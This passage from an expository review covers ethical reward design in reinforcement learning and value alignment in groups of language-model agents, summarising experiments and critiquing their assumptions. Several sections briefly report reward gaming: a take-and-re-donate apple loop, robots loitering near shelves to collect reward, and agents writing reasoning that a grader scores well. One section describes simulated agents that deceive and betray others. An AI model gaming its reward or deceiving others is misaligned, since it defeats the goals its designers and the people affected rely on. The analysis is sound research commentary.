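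For any alternative policy, the weight must likewise exceed the agent's personal gain from behaving worse divided by the resulting ethical loss. A world with a limited number of states and actions has a limited number of fixed policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it makes the ethical policy best. A weight is therefore always large enough if it exceeds the agent's largest possible personal gain divided by the smallest possible ethical loss.

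That simple bound can be far higher than necessary. Suppose the robot can also edge forward a little, for an individual return of 11 and an ethical return of 3.9. The gain is 1 and the ethical loss 0.1, so w must now exceed 10. The bound would be 50, because it divides the gain from pushing ahead (5) by the loss from edging forward (0.1). Small offences can require larger weights than serious ones, because the weight needed depends on how much an agent gains for each unit of ethical loss.

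The argument also depends on the world being finite. If the robot could edge forward by any distance x, gaining √x and losing x, the ratio of gain to loss would be 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks. No weight would then stop the robot from edging forward slightly. A designer might accept that or add a fixed penalty for moving at all.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

The weighted sum works here because the designer wants ethics to take priority. It can fail when the designer wants a compromise.

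Suppose a robot has three routes. The fast one scores 10 for the robot's task and 0 for ethics, the slow one scores 0 and 10, and the middle one scores 4 and 4. If the ethics score is multiplied by a weight w and added to the task score, the totals are 10, 10w and 4 + 4w. The middle route beats the fast one only if w is above 1.5, and it beats the slow one only if w is below about 0.67. No weight will therefore make the robot choose the middle route, even though neither other route is better on both scores.

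A robot that took the fast and slow routes equally often would average 5 on each score, which is better than the middle route, but half its trips would score 0 for ethics. A designer who cares about every trip would have to judge distributions of episodes instead of averages. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) takes up this approach.

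Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training with several separate rewards to serve people with different values, partly because a single reward can be a poor guide when values conflict. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that it doesn't affect their method, because the policy with the highest ethical return is always optimal once the weight w is large enough. The slow route, for example, is optimal for any w above 1.

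Designers can extend this priority to several values by ranking them. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) do so for a single agent, a self-driving car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, which stands for the car's own objective. They guarantee that the car learns to follow the ranking, and it drives differently when the ranking changes. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind in which achievement may never come first. Without that restriction, a ranking could put the car's journey above safety.

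### A weight for several agents

With several agents, each agent's gains and losses depend on what the others do, so a weight on the ethical reward that is large enough alongside some agents may be too small alongside others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that every agent have a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do and that also gives the highest individual return among its ethical options. They prove that in a finite game of this kind, a large enough weight makes these policies dominant. An agent can then learn to behave ethically without predicting the other agents' behaviour.

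To find the smallest such weight, their process first computes each agent's ethical policy. It fixes the other agents' behaviour arbitrarily, for example by having them stand still, and solves the agent's problem with ethics ahead of its own task. The resulting policy is the same whatever the others do. The process then calculates the weight each agent needs when all the others follow their ethical policies, and uses the largest of these weights for everyone.

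This second calculation also depends on an agent being hardest to motivate when everybody else already behaves well. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind cases like a child drowning in a shallow pond, where one rescuer is enough. If that condition fails, the process may return too small a weight, although a large enough one still exists.

When every agent has the same weight, some receive a stronger incentive than they need. The researchers could set individual weights, but they consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good deed.

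### Apples and a donation box

They tested the process on a version of the Gathering Game, in which two agents collect apples on a grid of twelve cells. Apples grow in three of the cells, and each agent needs ten apples to survive. When both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

An agent loses a point at every step while it has fewer than ten apples, gains a point for each apple it picks up, and loses a point for each one it donates. The ethical reward represents beneficence, the value of helping others. An agent with more than ten apples earns 0.7 for a donation if the donation box has room, and an agent that already has enough loses 1 for taking from the box.

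A donation thus subtracts 1 from an agent's reward and adds 0.7w, so it raises the immediate reward only if w is above about 1.43. The process found somewhat higher weights, presumably because a donation also affects the rewards an agent can get later. When the box held five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other needed 1.6, so both received 2.6. The weights were 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and 1.9 for one that holds fifteen.

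The agents then learned separately by Q-learning, a standard method that stores the expected return for each action in each state. The table shows the average number of apples at the end of 50 test runs.

| Reward | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | In the box | Runs in which both survived | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Combined, box for 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
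| Combined, box for 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Combined, box for 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The stronger agent secured its own ten apples and then began to donate. The weaker one took apples until it had enough, and in some runs it later donated too. The Gini index here includes a correction for small groups, so it can reach 1 even with two agents.

The survival result is impressive, but the fall in inequality is less so. With the largest box, both agents end up with fewer apples than with the smallest, and about 15 apples lie unused in the box. Inequality falls mainly because the stronger agent loses more than the weaker one, a case of levelling down. The agents learned to donate whether or not anybody needs the apples, because they are rewarded for donating either way.

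The researchers also gave agents the two rewards separately, using a learning method that ranks them. When the method put ethics first, both agents survived, though the stronger one finished with about five fewer apples than under the combined reward. When the method put the agent's own task first, only the stronger agent survived. This supports the environment designer's approach, because an operator who can't choose the learning method can't ensure that agents put ethics first.

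### The same apple again and again

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the scale of the ethical reward doesn't matter because the process adjusts the weight to compensate. They say the agents in the game would learn the same behaviour if a donation earned 2.34 instead of 0.7. This would be an advantage over the weighted scores for the market's robot speeds, where a change of scale could change the winner.

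But the claim fails in their game. Suppose the box is full and an agent has more than enough apples. It can take an apple from the box, for a penalty of 1, then donate it back, and repeat this forever. If donating earns 0.7, each cycle loses 0.3 in ethical reward. If it earns 2.34, each cycle gains 1.34, or 0.87 after discounting. The process adds praise and penalties together when it works out the ethical policies, so it would treat this loop as the behaviour to aim for. Any donation reward above 1.25 has this effect.

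The proof is correct, but it assumes that each agent has a policy that is best on both penalties and praise, and the game doesn't quite satisfy this. An agent that never breaks the rule can't earn as much praise as one that keeps emptying and refilling the box, even when a donation earns only 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that the condition holds, but they overlook this loop. Their agents behaved well because the penalty happened to be larger than the praise.

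More serious conflicts would break the same condition. If a robot can reach an injured person only by driving through a closed aisle, no policy can both keep every rule and earn the most praise. The method then gives no guarantee, and the designer has to decide how to weigh a rescue against a violation. The designer could also add an exception to the rule, but that requires foreseeing the case.

### Larger worlds and partial views

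The original process requires that every agent sees the whole state and that the learning method reliably finds the best policy. Even in the small game, the researchers had to simplify the apple counts, which cut the number of states from more than 5 million to 18,432. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) drops both requirements. Its game has more than 10⁶⁴ possible states and five agents, which each see only part of a larger grid and learn with neural networks instead of tables.

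The researchers first train a reference policy for all the agents together, using an algorithm that puts ethics ahead of the individual task. They then look for the lowest weight on the ethical reward at which agents trained on the combined reward behave about as ethically as the reference. They use a binary search, which halves the range of possible weights with each test. The range starts at 0 to 10, so they test 5 first. If 5 is enough, they test 2.5 next, and if it isn't, they test 7.5. They stop when the range is narrower than 0.2.

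In this version, each agent needs 40 apples and the box holds 15. Efficient agents pick up an apple in 85% of attempts, and inefficient ones in 15%. When two of the five agents were efficient, the search accepted 5 and 2.5, rejected four lower values between 1.25 and 2.34375, and returned 2.5. When four were efficient, it returned about 1.72. Each search took six training runs, plus the one for the reference policy.

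The researchers then trained new agents separately with the chosen weights. All five agents survived in 100% of the runs with two efficient agents and in 98% of those with four. When agents were trained without any ethical reward, all five survived in only 10% and 66% of runs, respectively.

These figures don't show the loss for the weakest agent. In the game with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent's individual return fell from -7.93 under the reference policy to -18.10 after training on the combined reward. The efficient agents had learned to gather more apples, which left fewer for it. It usually survived, but probably spent longer below the threshold. The search couldn't detect this because it compares only the ethical return, summed over all agents, so one agent's generosity could offset another's bad conduct. The test also tolerates a difference of 4 in the total, which is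 about 10% of the reference total in one game and 14% in the other.

### The cost of too much weight

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns and barely improved their ethical returns, so choosing a huge weight is a poor substitute for searching for a suitable one.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, give figures for a similar game with two efficient and three inefficient agents, each of which needs 15 apples. They trained agents with no ethical reward and with a weight of 10, then used the results to calculate a lower weight. For one efficient agent, behaving ethically lowered individual return by about 39 points and raised ethical return by about 16. As with the robot in the aisle, dividing the loss by the gain gives the weight needed,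 here 2.5. The other efficient agent needed only about 2.1, so the researchers took the larger figure and added a small margin to get 2.6.

| Ethical weight | Individual return, efficient agents | Ethical return, efficient agents | Individual return, inefficient agents | Runs in which all survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -109 | -0.4 | -499 | 0% |
| 2.6 | -131 | 18.4 | -293 | 100% |
| 10 | -151 | 18.1 | -307 | 100% |

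On average, helping lowers an efficient agent's return by 22 points at a weight of 2.6 and by 42 at a weight of 10. The inefficient agents also do slightly worse at the higher weight. One likely reason is that a very large ethical reward obscures the signal from which agents learn to gather apples efficiently. The researchers also warn that large rewards can make neural network training unstable.

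They state that this approximate method has no theoretical guarantee, since neural networks may not settle on the best policy. The evidence for it is therefore experimental and comes entirely from variants of one game.

### Two robots and a fallen shelf

The designer's guarantee is also weaker in the 2025 papers. In the 2023 paper, the designer aims for a game in which ethical behaviour is dominant. In both 2025 papers, a game counts as ethical if at least one of its equilibria is ethical, but the agents may not reach that equilibrium.

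In a hypothetical example, a shelf has fallen across an exit in the market, and it takes two robots to lift it. A robot that goes to the shelf loses 2 points of individual return. If both go, they lift it and each gets an ethical reward of 3. If only one goes, it gets no ethical reward.

If w is above 2/3, both robots helping is an equilibrium, since each gets 3w - 2 and would get 0 by staying away. But both ignoring the shelf is also an equilibrium for any value of w, because a robot that goes alone only loses reward. So the game meets the 2025 definition even though the robots may never clear the exit. Under that definition, both ignoring the shelf is even an ethical equilibrium, since neither robot could earn more ethical reward by changing its behaviour alone.

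The weight still affects which equilibrium the robots are likely to learn. Suppose one robot expects the other to help with probability p. Going to the shelf is then the better choice if 3wp is greater than 2. With a weight of 0.7, the robot must be more than 95% sure that its partner will help, but with a weight of 4 it needs to be only about 17% sure. Choosing the lowest weight that makes cooperation an equilibrium therefore leaves cooperation most vulnerable to doubt about the partner.

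The binary search partly protects against this, because it trains agents at every weight it tests and would reject a weight at which they ended up ignoring the shelf. But this protection covers only the learning method used in the search, and the approach is meant to handle agents that learn in unknown ways. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained agents during the search with a shared component that had access to everyone's observations, then had them learn independently in the final test. This change of method provides useful evidence, but both methods belong to the same family. The gathering game is also an easy test of this problem, because a donation earns its reward whatever the other agents do.

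The fallen shelf example doesn't meet the original conditions, because helping isn't best for a robot whose partner stays away. A designer could meet them by rewarding each robot for going to the shelf, whether or not the other one comes. Helping would then be dominant for any w above 2/3. But robots could collect this reward by gathering around shelves that nobody lifts, so the ethical reward would be a worse measure of what people want. Checking whether a game meets the conditions is hard in general, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave a method for doing so to future work.

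### Who writes the ethical reward

All these methods take the ethical reward as given. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues warn that agents will pursue a mistaken or malicious specification as readily as a good one, and they want an expert in ethics to oversee any real application. The donation loop suggests that the expert should also watch how agents respond to the reward, since the reward values alone look harmless. Designers could instead learn the reward from people's comparisons, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, but a strong incentive would then amplify any errors in the learned reward.

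In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise reward-based machine ethics in general, not the work on ethical weights in particular. They argue that combining several moral considerations into one number hides the trade-offs between them, encourages agents to game the measure, and makes the outcome depend on scales that nobody can justify.

That work partly answers the criticism. Because ethics comes first, there is no hidden trade-off between a robot's deliveries and its duties, and when the conditions hold, the scale of the ethical reward makes no difference. But the criticism still applies in full to the ethical reward itself. Whether the agents share apples or shuffle them depends on whether a donation is worth 0.7 or 2.34, and that choice weighs praise against blame in a way that is hidden once both are combined into a single number.

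Ghasemi and Crowley also want agents to have lasting dispositions, meaning habits that survive a change of incentives or partners. Rewards alone may not produce these. A robot that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator would probably stop donating once it was no longer rewarded for it. Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing for lasting dispositions by reversing incentives and swapping partners. They also recommend a method that penalises an agent for straying from a template of virtuous behaviour. But the penalty also has a weight, so the agent still maximises a single number, its reward minus the weighted penalty. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any such method can avoid this, and suggest that the limitation may lie in reinforcement learning itself.

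Another alternative is to give a learning agent explicit reasons. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It must avoid knocking people into the river and rescue anyone who falls in. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a human judge tells it that the person's danger was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this to its list of rules. The list also records which duty takes priority in a conflict. Separate software components then make the robot carry out the duty, so it doesn't need a number for how much a life is worth compared with a late package. Dargasz compared a prototype with an agent trained in an ethical environment and considers the prototype's results promising, but acknowledges its limitations. Like other methods of explicit reasoning,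 this design requires access to the robot's software.

Comparisons like this are rare. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the field in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that changing the reward was the most common way to make learning agents ethical. Few research teams shared test settings, and most compared their ethical agents only with agents that had no ethical component. The 40% survival rate in the first gathering game is a baseline of that kind. Beating it shows that the ethical reward is much better than nothing, but an operator choosing a method for the market would also want to know how the reward compares with a simple rule, such as requiring any robot that passes the fallen shelf to stop and call for help.

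## Groups of language-model agents

The methods described so far represent a value in an identifiable component, such as a scoring function, a ranking or a reward, but a language-model agent has no such component. It combines a language model, which learns to write by training on very large amounts of text, with instructions, a memory and tools that let it act, for example by booking flights or writing code.

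A language-model agent's values come from several sources. The text used in early training reflects the attitudes of its writers. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and on rewards from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. Anthropic also gives its model Claude a written "constitution", which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The company that deploys the agent adds instructions and often a role, such as buyer or auditor. Finally, the group's organisation determines what information each agent sees and which agent makes the final decision.

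Tzeng and Dignum call an approach implicit if the system relies on patterns in data and doesn't represent values directly. If a designer tells several such agents to be fair, each relies on the meaning of fairness its own model learned from data, and there is usually no written definition to check it against.

### Levels of values and forms of organisation

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 publications and sorts values by how widely they apply. Macro-level values, such as fairness, avoiding harm and Schwartz's ten values, are meant for everyone. Meso-level values, such as the European Union's emphasis on privacy and dignity, belong to a nation, culture or industry. Micro-level values, such as a company's principles for choosing between job applicants, belong to one organisation and its tasks.

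Higher levels constrain lower ones, and a more specialised system must satisfy more levels. A general-purpose assistant mainly has to respect the macro level, while one company's recruitment system also has to meet national labour law and the company's own standards. Zeng and colleagues cite Amazon's résumé-screening system, which discriminated against women and was eventually abandoned. They want such a system to comply with the law and protect equality and privacy before it tries to improve recruitment.

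This order helps resolve conflicts between levels, but not between two values on the same level. If privacy and safety conflict at the macro level, there is no higher level to decide between them. The scheme also leaves out individuals' values, so it can't represent two market users who agree on every principle but weigh safety differently.

Zeng and colleagues borrow the distinction between mechanistic and organic structures from the study of human organisations. In a mechanistic structure, a central agent gives orders and the others obey. The designer can concentrate on aligning the central agent, but agents further down may receive only a filtered version of its values. In an organic structure, agents deal with one another as equals. One misaligned agent does less damage, but conflicts take more effort to resolve and it is harder to say who is responsible for an outcome. Hybrid structures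 combine central direction with some local freedom. These are plausible expectations rather than measurements, based partly on how people behave in companies.

The survey found little work on value alignment in groups of language-model agents, and most of it dealt with theory or algorithms rather than particular applications. Zeng and colleagues call for research on how to design agents' interactions and organisation, and on the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. These protocols can connect an agent to a tool whose data conflicts with the agent's values, or allow one agent's misconduct to spread to others. Zeng and colleagues also want continuous evaluation that uses few resources at all three levels, and shared data, since companies with private systems tend to keep useful examples to themselves.

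### Architectures that protect a value

Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, argue that filtering the system's final answer, a common safeguard, comes too late, because private or biased information may already have influenced earlier steps. They propose three ways of arranging agents, each protecting one value.

The privacy pattern assigns each kind of sensitive data to a separate agent, so a medical agent sees only medical records and a financial agent only financial ones. Before releasing anything, each agent replaces exact details with broader ones, such as giving an income range instead of a salary. These agents can't contact one another. They send their results to a coordinator, which can't read the records and consults as few agents as the task requires. For example, it consults only the medical agent when a user asks for a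 high blood pressure treatment, but also the financial agent if the treatment must be affordable.

In that second case, the coordinator presents the two results without merging the personal data behind them. Suppose the medical agent lists treatments at €20, €60 and €150 a month, and the financial agent reports that the user can spend up to €100. Somebody still has to match the treatments to the budget, and if the coordinator does it, it learns something about both the user's health and finances. If it could keep asking for narrower ranges, it would soon learn exactly how much the user can spend, so the designer would also have to limit repeated questions.

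The pluralism pattern has no coordinator. Each agent argues for an assigned position and can contact all the others directly. A consensus measure tracks how much they disagree, and if the discussion stalls or polarises, the system nudges them towards a compromise. If they still disagree, the user sees all the positions and decides. In the paper's example, three agents with nationalist, environmental and minority viewpoints gather news about a climate summit from different sources. No agent controls the result, but whoever chose the three positions and designed the nudges strongly influences it.

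The fairness pattern divides the work into planning, review and execution. An agent proposes a plan without acting on it. A second component inspects the plan and activates only the guard agents it needs, each of which looks for one kind of bias, such as bias by gender or religion. If a guard can't correct a problem, a person decides. In one example, a recruiter asks the system to rank two candidates for a programming job, and it ranks a man above a better-qualified woman. The gender guard flags the ranking, and the recruiter chooses the woman.

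This example doesn't quite follow the pattern, because the guard finds the bias in a ranking the system has already produced. A plan to compare the candidates' experience and then rank them would probably have looked harmless. Guards may therefore have to check intermediate results as well as plans, which takes more work.

Pesare and colleagues present their paper as a vision and did not build or test any of these systems. They illustrate each pattern with a scenario and leave measures of success and ways of combining the patterns to future work. Combining them will be difficult because the privacy pattern needs a coordinator and forbids the other agents from talking to one another, while the pluralism pattern does the opposite.

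### Assigned values in conversation

The pluralism pattern also depends on each agent holding the position it receives. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested this in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* with 1,238 agents created from real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each agent received a description of the person, a communication style and a position on each of two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival and security to self-expression.

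Pairs of agents then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations on average and kept a summary of each in its memory. Another language model judged which values each agent expressed. The researchers repeated the simulation with three models. They then ran a smaller version with 82 agents that received only their values, with no details such as age, country or religion.

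| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Same, with values only | Values drifted later (full simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

Most agents failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, and few changed much afterwards. When the researchers also accepted a balanced impression as a success, the rates rose only to 52.5%, 47.5% and 37.1%. Most of the failing agents came across as leaning in a direction that did not match their profile, so the failures were not mainly due to topics that gave agents no reason to reveal their values, as when a talk about retail jobs never touches on religion.

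Personal details seem to interfere with the assigned values, perhaps because the model uses its associations with people of that age or country. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers chose the 82 agents to cover the combinations of values evenly, so the two samples contained different mixtures of profiles. Agents instructed to be persuasive were the least faithful, with odds of failure three to five times as high as the comparison group's. This is a problem for the pluralism pattern, in which agents have to argue.

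The low drift is limited evidence of stability. Atif and colleagues compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history. Because that history includes the first two conversations, averaging hides part of any later change. An agent that expresses its model's usual views from the start also has little to drift away from.

Together, the errors changed the population's overall mix of values. The share of agents with a profile that was both traditional and survival-oriented rose from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. Moderates became rarer with all three models. A council that used such agents to predict how residents would react to a new rule would be relying on a population whose mix of values differed from the residents' own.

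### Stated values and costly choices

Some researchers would expect this gap between assigned and expressed values. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of agents' values, is based on the view that people and programs reveal their priorities most reliably when they have to give up one good thing for another. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found that language models' choices often diverge from the values they state. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game framed in moral terms. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs.

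This is a good reason not to measure a model's values by asking it about them. It is a weaker reason not to instruct a model to hold a value, because such instructions do change agents' behavior, though not always as the designer intended.

In a small case study in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4o played an IT professional deciding how to spend the evening after an exhausting day. The researchers set self-direction at 0.9 and varied hedonism, the value placed on pleasure, from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6. The researchers consider this unrealistically rigid, since even very self-directed people often rest after such a day.

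The model may have just followed the weights. If the gym serves only self-direction and resting serves only pleasure, a weighted sum favours the gym by 0.9 to 0.6 every evening, however tired the person is. The meal robot described earlier avoided this problem by tracking the current level of each value, so that a neglected value became more urgent.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a language-model agent that adapts in a similar way, for example by sleeping when exhausted before pursuing achievement. Another language model estimates how much each step of a plan would contribute to each value, which provides a grounding that nobody had to write by hand. The researchers showed pairs of action sequences to 13 people and concluded that the model's scores matched human judgement well. This is a promising way to obtain groundings, but the panel was small and the agent acted alone.

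### A community of 25 agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied what happens when every agent in a community is given the same value. They simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents with three factories. Each day, an agent chooses where to work and may send messages, give resources away or attack another agent. Agents that can't cover their daily consumption die. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers wrote instructions to strengthen or weaken it, checked with questionnaires that the agents' answers had shifted, and measured how many agents survived over time.

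Weakening benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Strengthening power or stimulation kept the population small, while changing conformity had almost no effect. The researchers estimated the gap between the population's stable size and the size below which it tends to collapse. This gap was 19.0 without instructions and 5.4 when the agents lacked benevolence, so a much smaller shock could have destroyed the community. Survival fell abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, so a group could look healthy with a few such agents and fail with a few more.

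Other results are less intuitive, including some effects of values that sound harmless, such as tradition and benevolence. Tradition made the agents more cooperative and raised equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini index, from 0.5 to 0.7, but it slightly reduced the population. Benevolence was associated with more flattery as well as more generosity. Power was strongly associated with betrayal and deception, but also with some cooperation, possibly because agents need allies for an attack.

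The setting exaggerates the importance of benevolence. Under the published formula, 25 agents spread evenly over the factories produce about 17 units a day and consume about 25, so they will go hungry unless they reorganise their work. Zhang and colleagues call the simulation a stress test and warn against applying its thresholds to richer or better-regulated societies. A version using a different model, from the company Mistral, showed similar patterns but different thresholds. The researchers also acknowledge that instructing agents to change one value may affect others, and that the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour may share their biases.

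### Sharing a resource

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, and found that most groups failed to preserve it. *Draining the Energy Commons* later tested whether such a failure is avoidable. Four copies of one model each run a household that produces electricity by day and needs more at night than it has stored. Each agent has to keep its own household supplied and can draw on a shared reserve. The agents can't communicate and aren't told to cooperate.

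The four households together need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much, the agents preserved it almost perfectly. In the scarcest condition it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, so the households could have sustained it by saving a combined 1.83 kWh a night, less than 5% of their total night-time demand. Instead they drew it down, and by the fifth to seventh of 24 rounds it had fallen below the level at which it regrows fastest. Averaged over the run, the reserve was 39% below that level with GPT-5.4-mini, 46% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 58% with Grok 4.3.

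The researchers calculated how purely selfish households would act depending on how much they value the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, they sustain the reserve because each will need it later. With 0.90, they deplete it to 58% below the best level, the same shortfall as Grok's. Selfish instructions alone were therefore not enough to cause the agents' failure; the agents also had to give later rounds too little weight.

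That may not be entirely the models' fault. A discount factor of 0.95 suits a household that expects about 20 more rounds, and 0.90 suits one that expects about ten. The agents did not know how long the simulation would last, so an agent that guessed ten rounds could have used up the reserve without making a mistake. The experiment would be more conclusive if the agents were told the expected length.

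Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of up to 256 agents, some of which had instructions to care about the group. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half of the instructions used words such as "altruistic" or "collective", and the other half used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". Because each strategy is a fixed program, people can inspect it before using it, and hundreds can play with little computation.

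There were three games. In the public goods game, all contributions are doubled and shared equally among the players. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the resource game, players take a little or a lot from a stock that regrows.

The instructions clearly affected how often the strategies cooperated. In the public goods game, GPT's collective strategies cooperated 67% of the time and its selfish ones 9%, compared with only 39% and 14% for Gemini. In practice, "collective" also meant different things for different models. Collective strategies from Claude and GPT tended to cooperate if at least one of three other players had cooperated in the previous round, while Gemini's tended to do so only if all three had.

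These differences determined whether strategies meant to benefit the group succeeded. In the resource game, groups of collective Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size, but a group of 64 collective Gemini strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare. In the collective risk game, contributions beyond the required half bring no benefit, so a group of 64 in which everyone contributes reaches only about 75% on the study's welfare scale, where 0% is the worst possible result and 100% the best. The players needed to agree on who would contribute but had no way to do so.

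Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

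Large groups did worse in every game. In the public goods game, someone who contributes 1 unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups of cooperators can also do so well that other users copy them. The simulation doesn't predict what will happen with real users, who may stay with a familiar assistant or care about more than payoffs. But it does show a pressure that a developer can't remove by giving one assistant good values, because its user can switch to a more selfish one.

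### Moral rewards and written rules

Some researchers have tried to train models to behave better, using rewards like those in the previous section. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a fixed strategy that copies its opponent's last move or a second model that was also being trained. The model's reward was the game's payoff plus a weighted moral judgement of its action.

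In this game, two cooperators get 3 points each, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 4, so betrayal gains 1 point in a single round. If the weight is 0.5, a moral penalty must exceed 2 to make betrayal unattractive in that round.

Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned anything general. The objection is fair, because an agent that has learned not to betray a partner in one simple game may not recognise betrayal in a contract negotiation.

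*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt* (2026) also tried rewarding agents' reasoning instead of their actions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each agent's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, partly by whether the reasoning supported the action. The researchers had not checked these scores against human moral judgements, so an agent could learn to write reasoning that scores well but that people would judge to be poor.

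Other researchers have varied the source of the training signal. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) trained five agents, one for each of five moral values such as care and loyalty. Each agent's reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that its answer respected its value. The classifier thus served as a learned grounding, but it scored answers to questions instead of states of a shared world. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used economists' formulas for a selfish and a moral player to generate examples of the best choices, then trained GPT-4o to imitate them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used no moral reward and adapted a training method that accounts for how the other player learns.

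These studies use two-player games, so their results are weak evidence of how a group of 64 would behave, where cooperation is much harder to sustain. The studies also do not use the earlier method of calculating the smallest sufficient weight. That calculation requires finding the best policy for a known game, which is rarely possible for a language model acting in the open world.

For larger groups, the evidence is strongest for written rules. In the six-agent experiment described earlier, evolved rules more than doubled the group's score compared with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A rule to deposit materials before doing anything else leaves a model little to interpret, whereas Gemini and GPT interpreted "collective" differently. Rules are also the only one of these tools that an operator such as the market's council can use.

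## Testing whether a system is aligned

An inspector has to check both that a finished system's builders implemented the values they specified, which Tzeng and Dignum call verification, and that the results match what people care about, which they call validation. A market robot that never exceeds 4 km/h passes verification if the specification sets that limit, even if shoppers still find it frightening. The inspector should start with the definitions of the values, because every later score depends on them.

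### Check the definitions on new cases

The inspector collects situations that the designer did not use when writing or learning the grounding, asks the people concerned to judge them, and compares their judgments with the grounding's scores. In the market, shoppers could watch recordings of two afternoons and say which was safer. If the grounding often ranks such pairs in the opposite order, later results about safety mean little.

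*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an early form of this check, the "ethical Turing test" of Anderson and colleagues. The evaluator compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's choice in the same dilemma. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the machine passes if its choices are similar enough. Passing shows that the machine agrees with that ethicist on those dilemmas. For dilemmas about blocked aisles, a wheelchair user would probably be a better judge than an ethicist.

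A formula's rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If hospital staff say that a treatment leaves a principle unaffected in 80% of cases, a formula that always answers "unaffected" will agree with them 80% of the time, even though it ignores the treatment. The inspector should therefore compare the formula's agreement rate with that of a constant answer, and with how often two people agree. The doctors in the study by Chandak and colleagues often disagreed about labels, so nobody should expect a formula to match one doctor's labels perfectly.

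The number of cases matters too. A formula that agrees with people on 36 of 45 new cases scores 80%, but its true rate of agreement could plausibly lie between 66% and 89%.

### Compare each value with a baseline

An alignment score of 0.6 means little unless it is compared with the system's score without its rules, or under the rules people live with now. This comparison is best made for one value at a time, because a combined score can hide a loss on one of them. For example, the tax rules that Montes and Sierra found for equality made most of the tax evaders rich.

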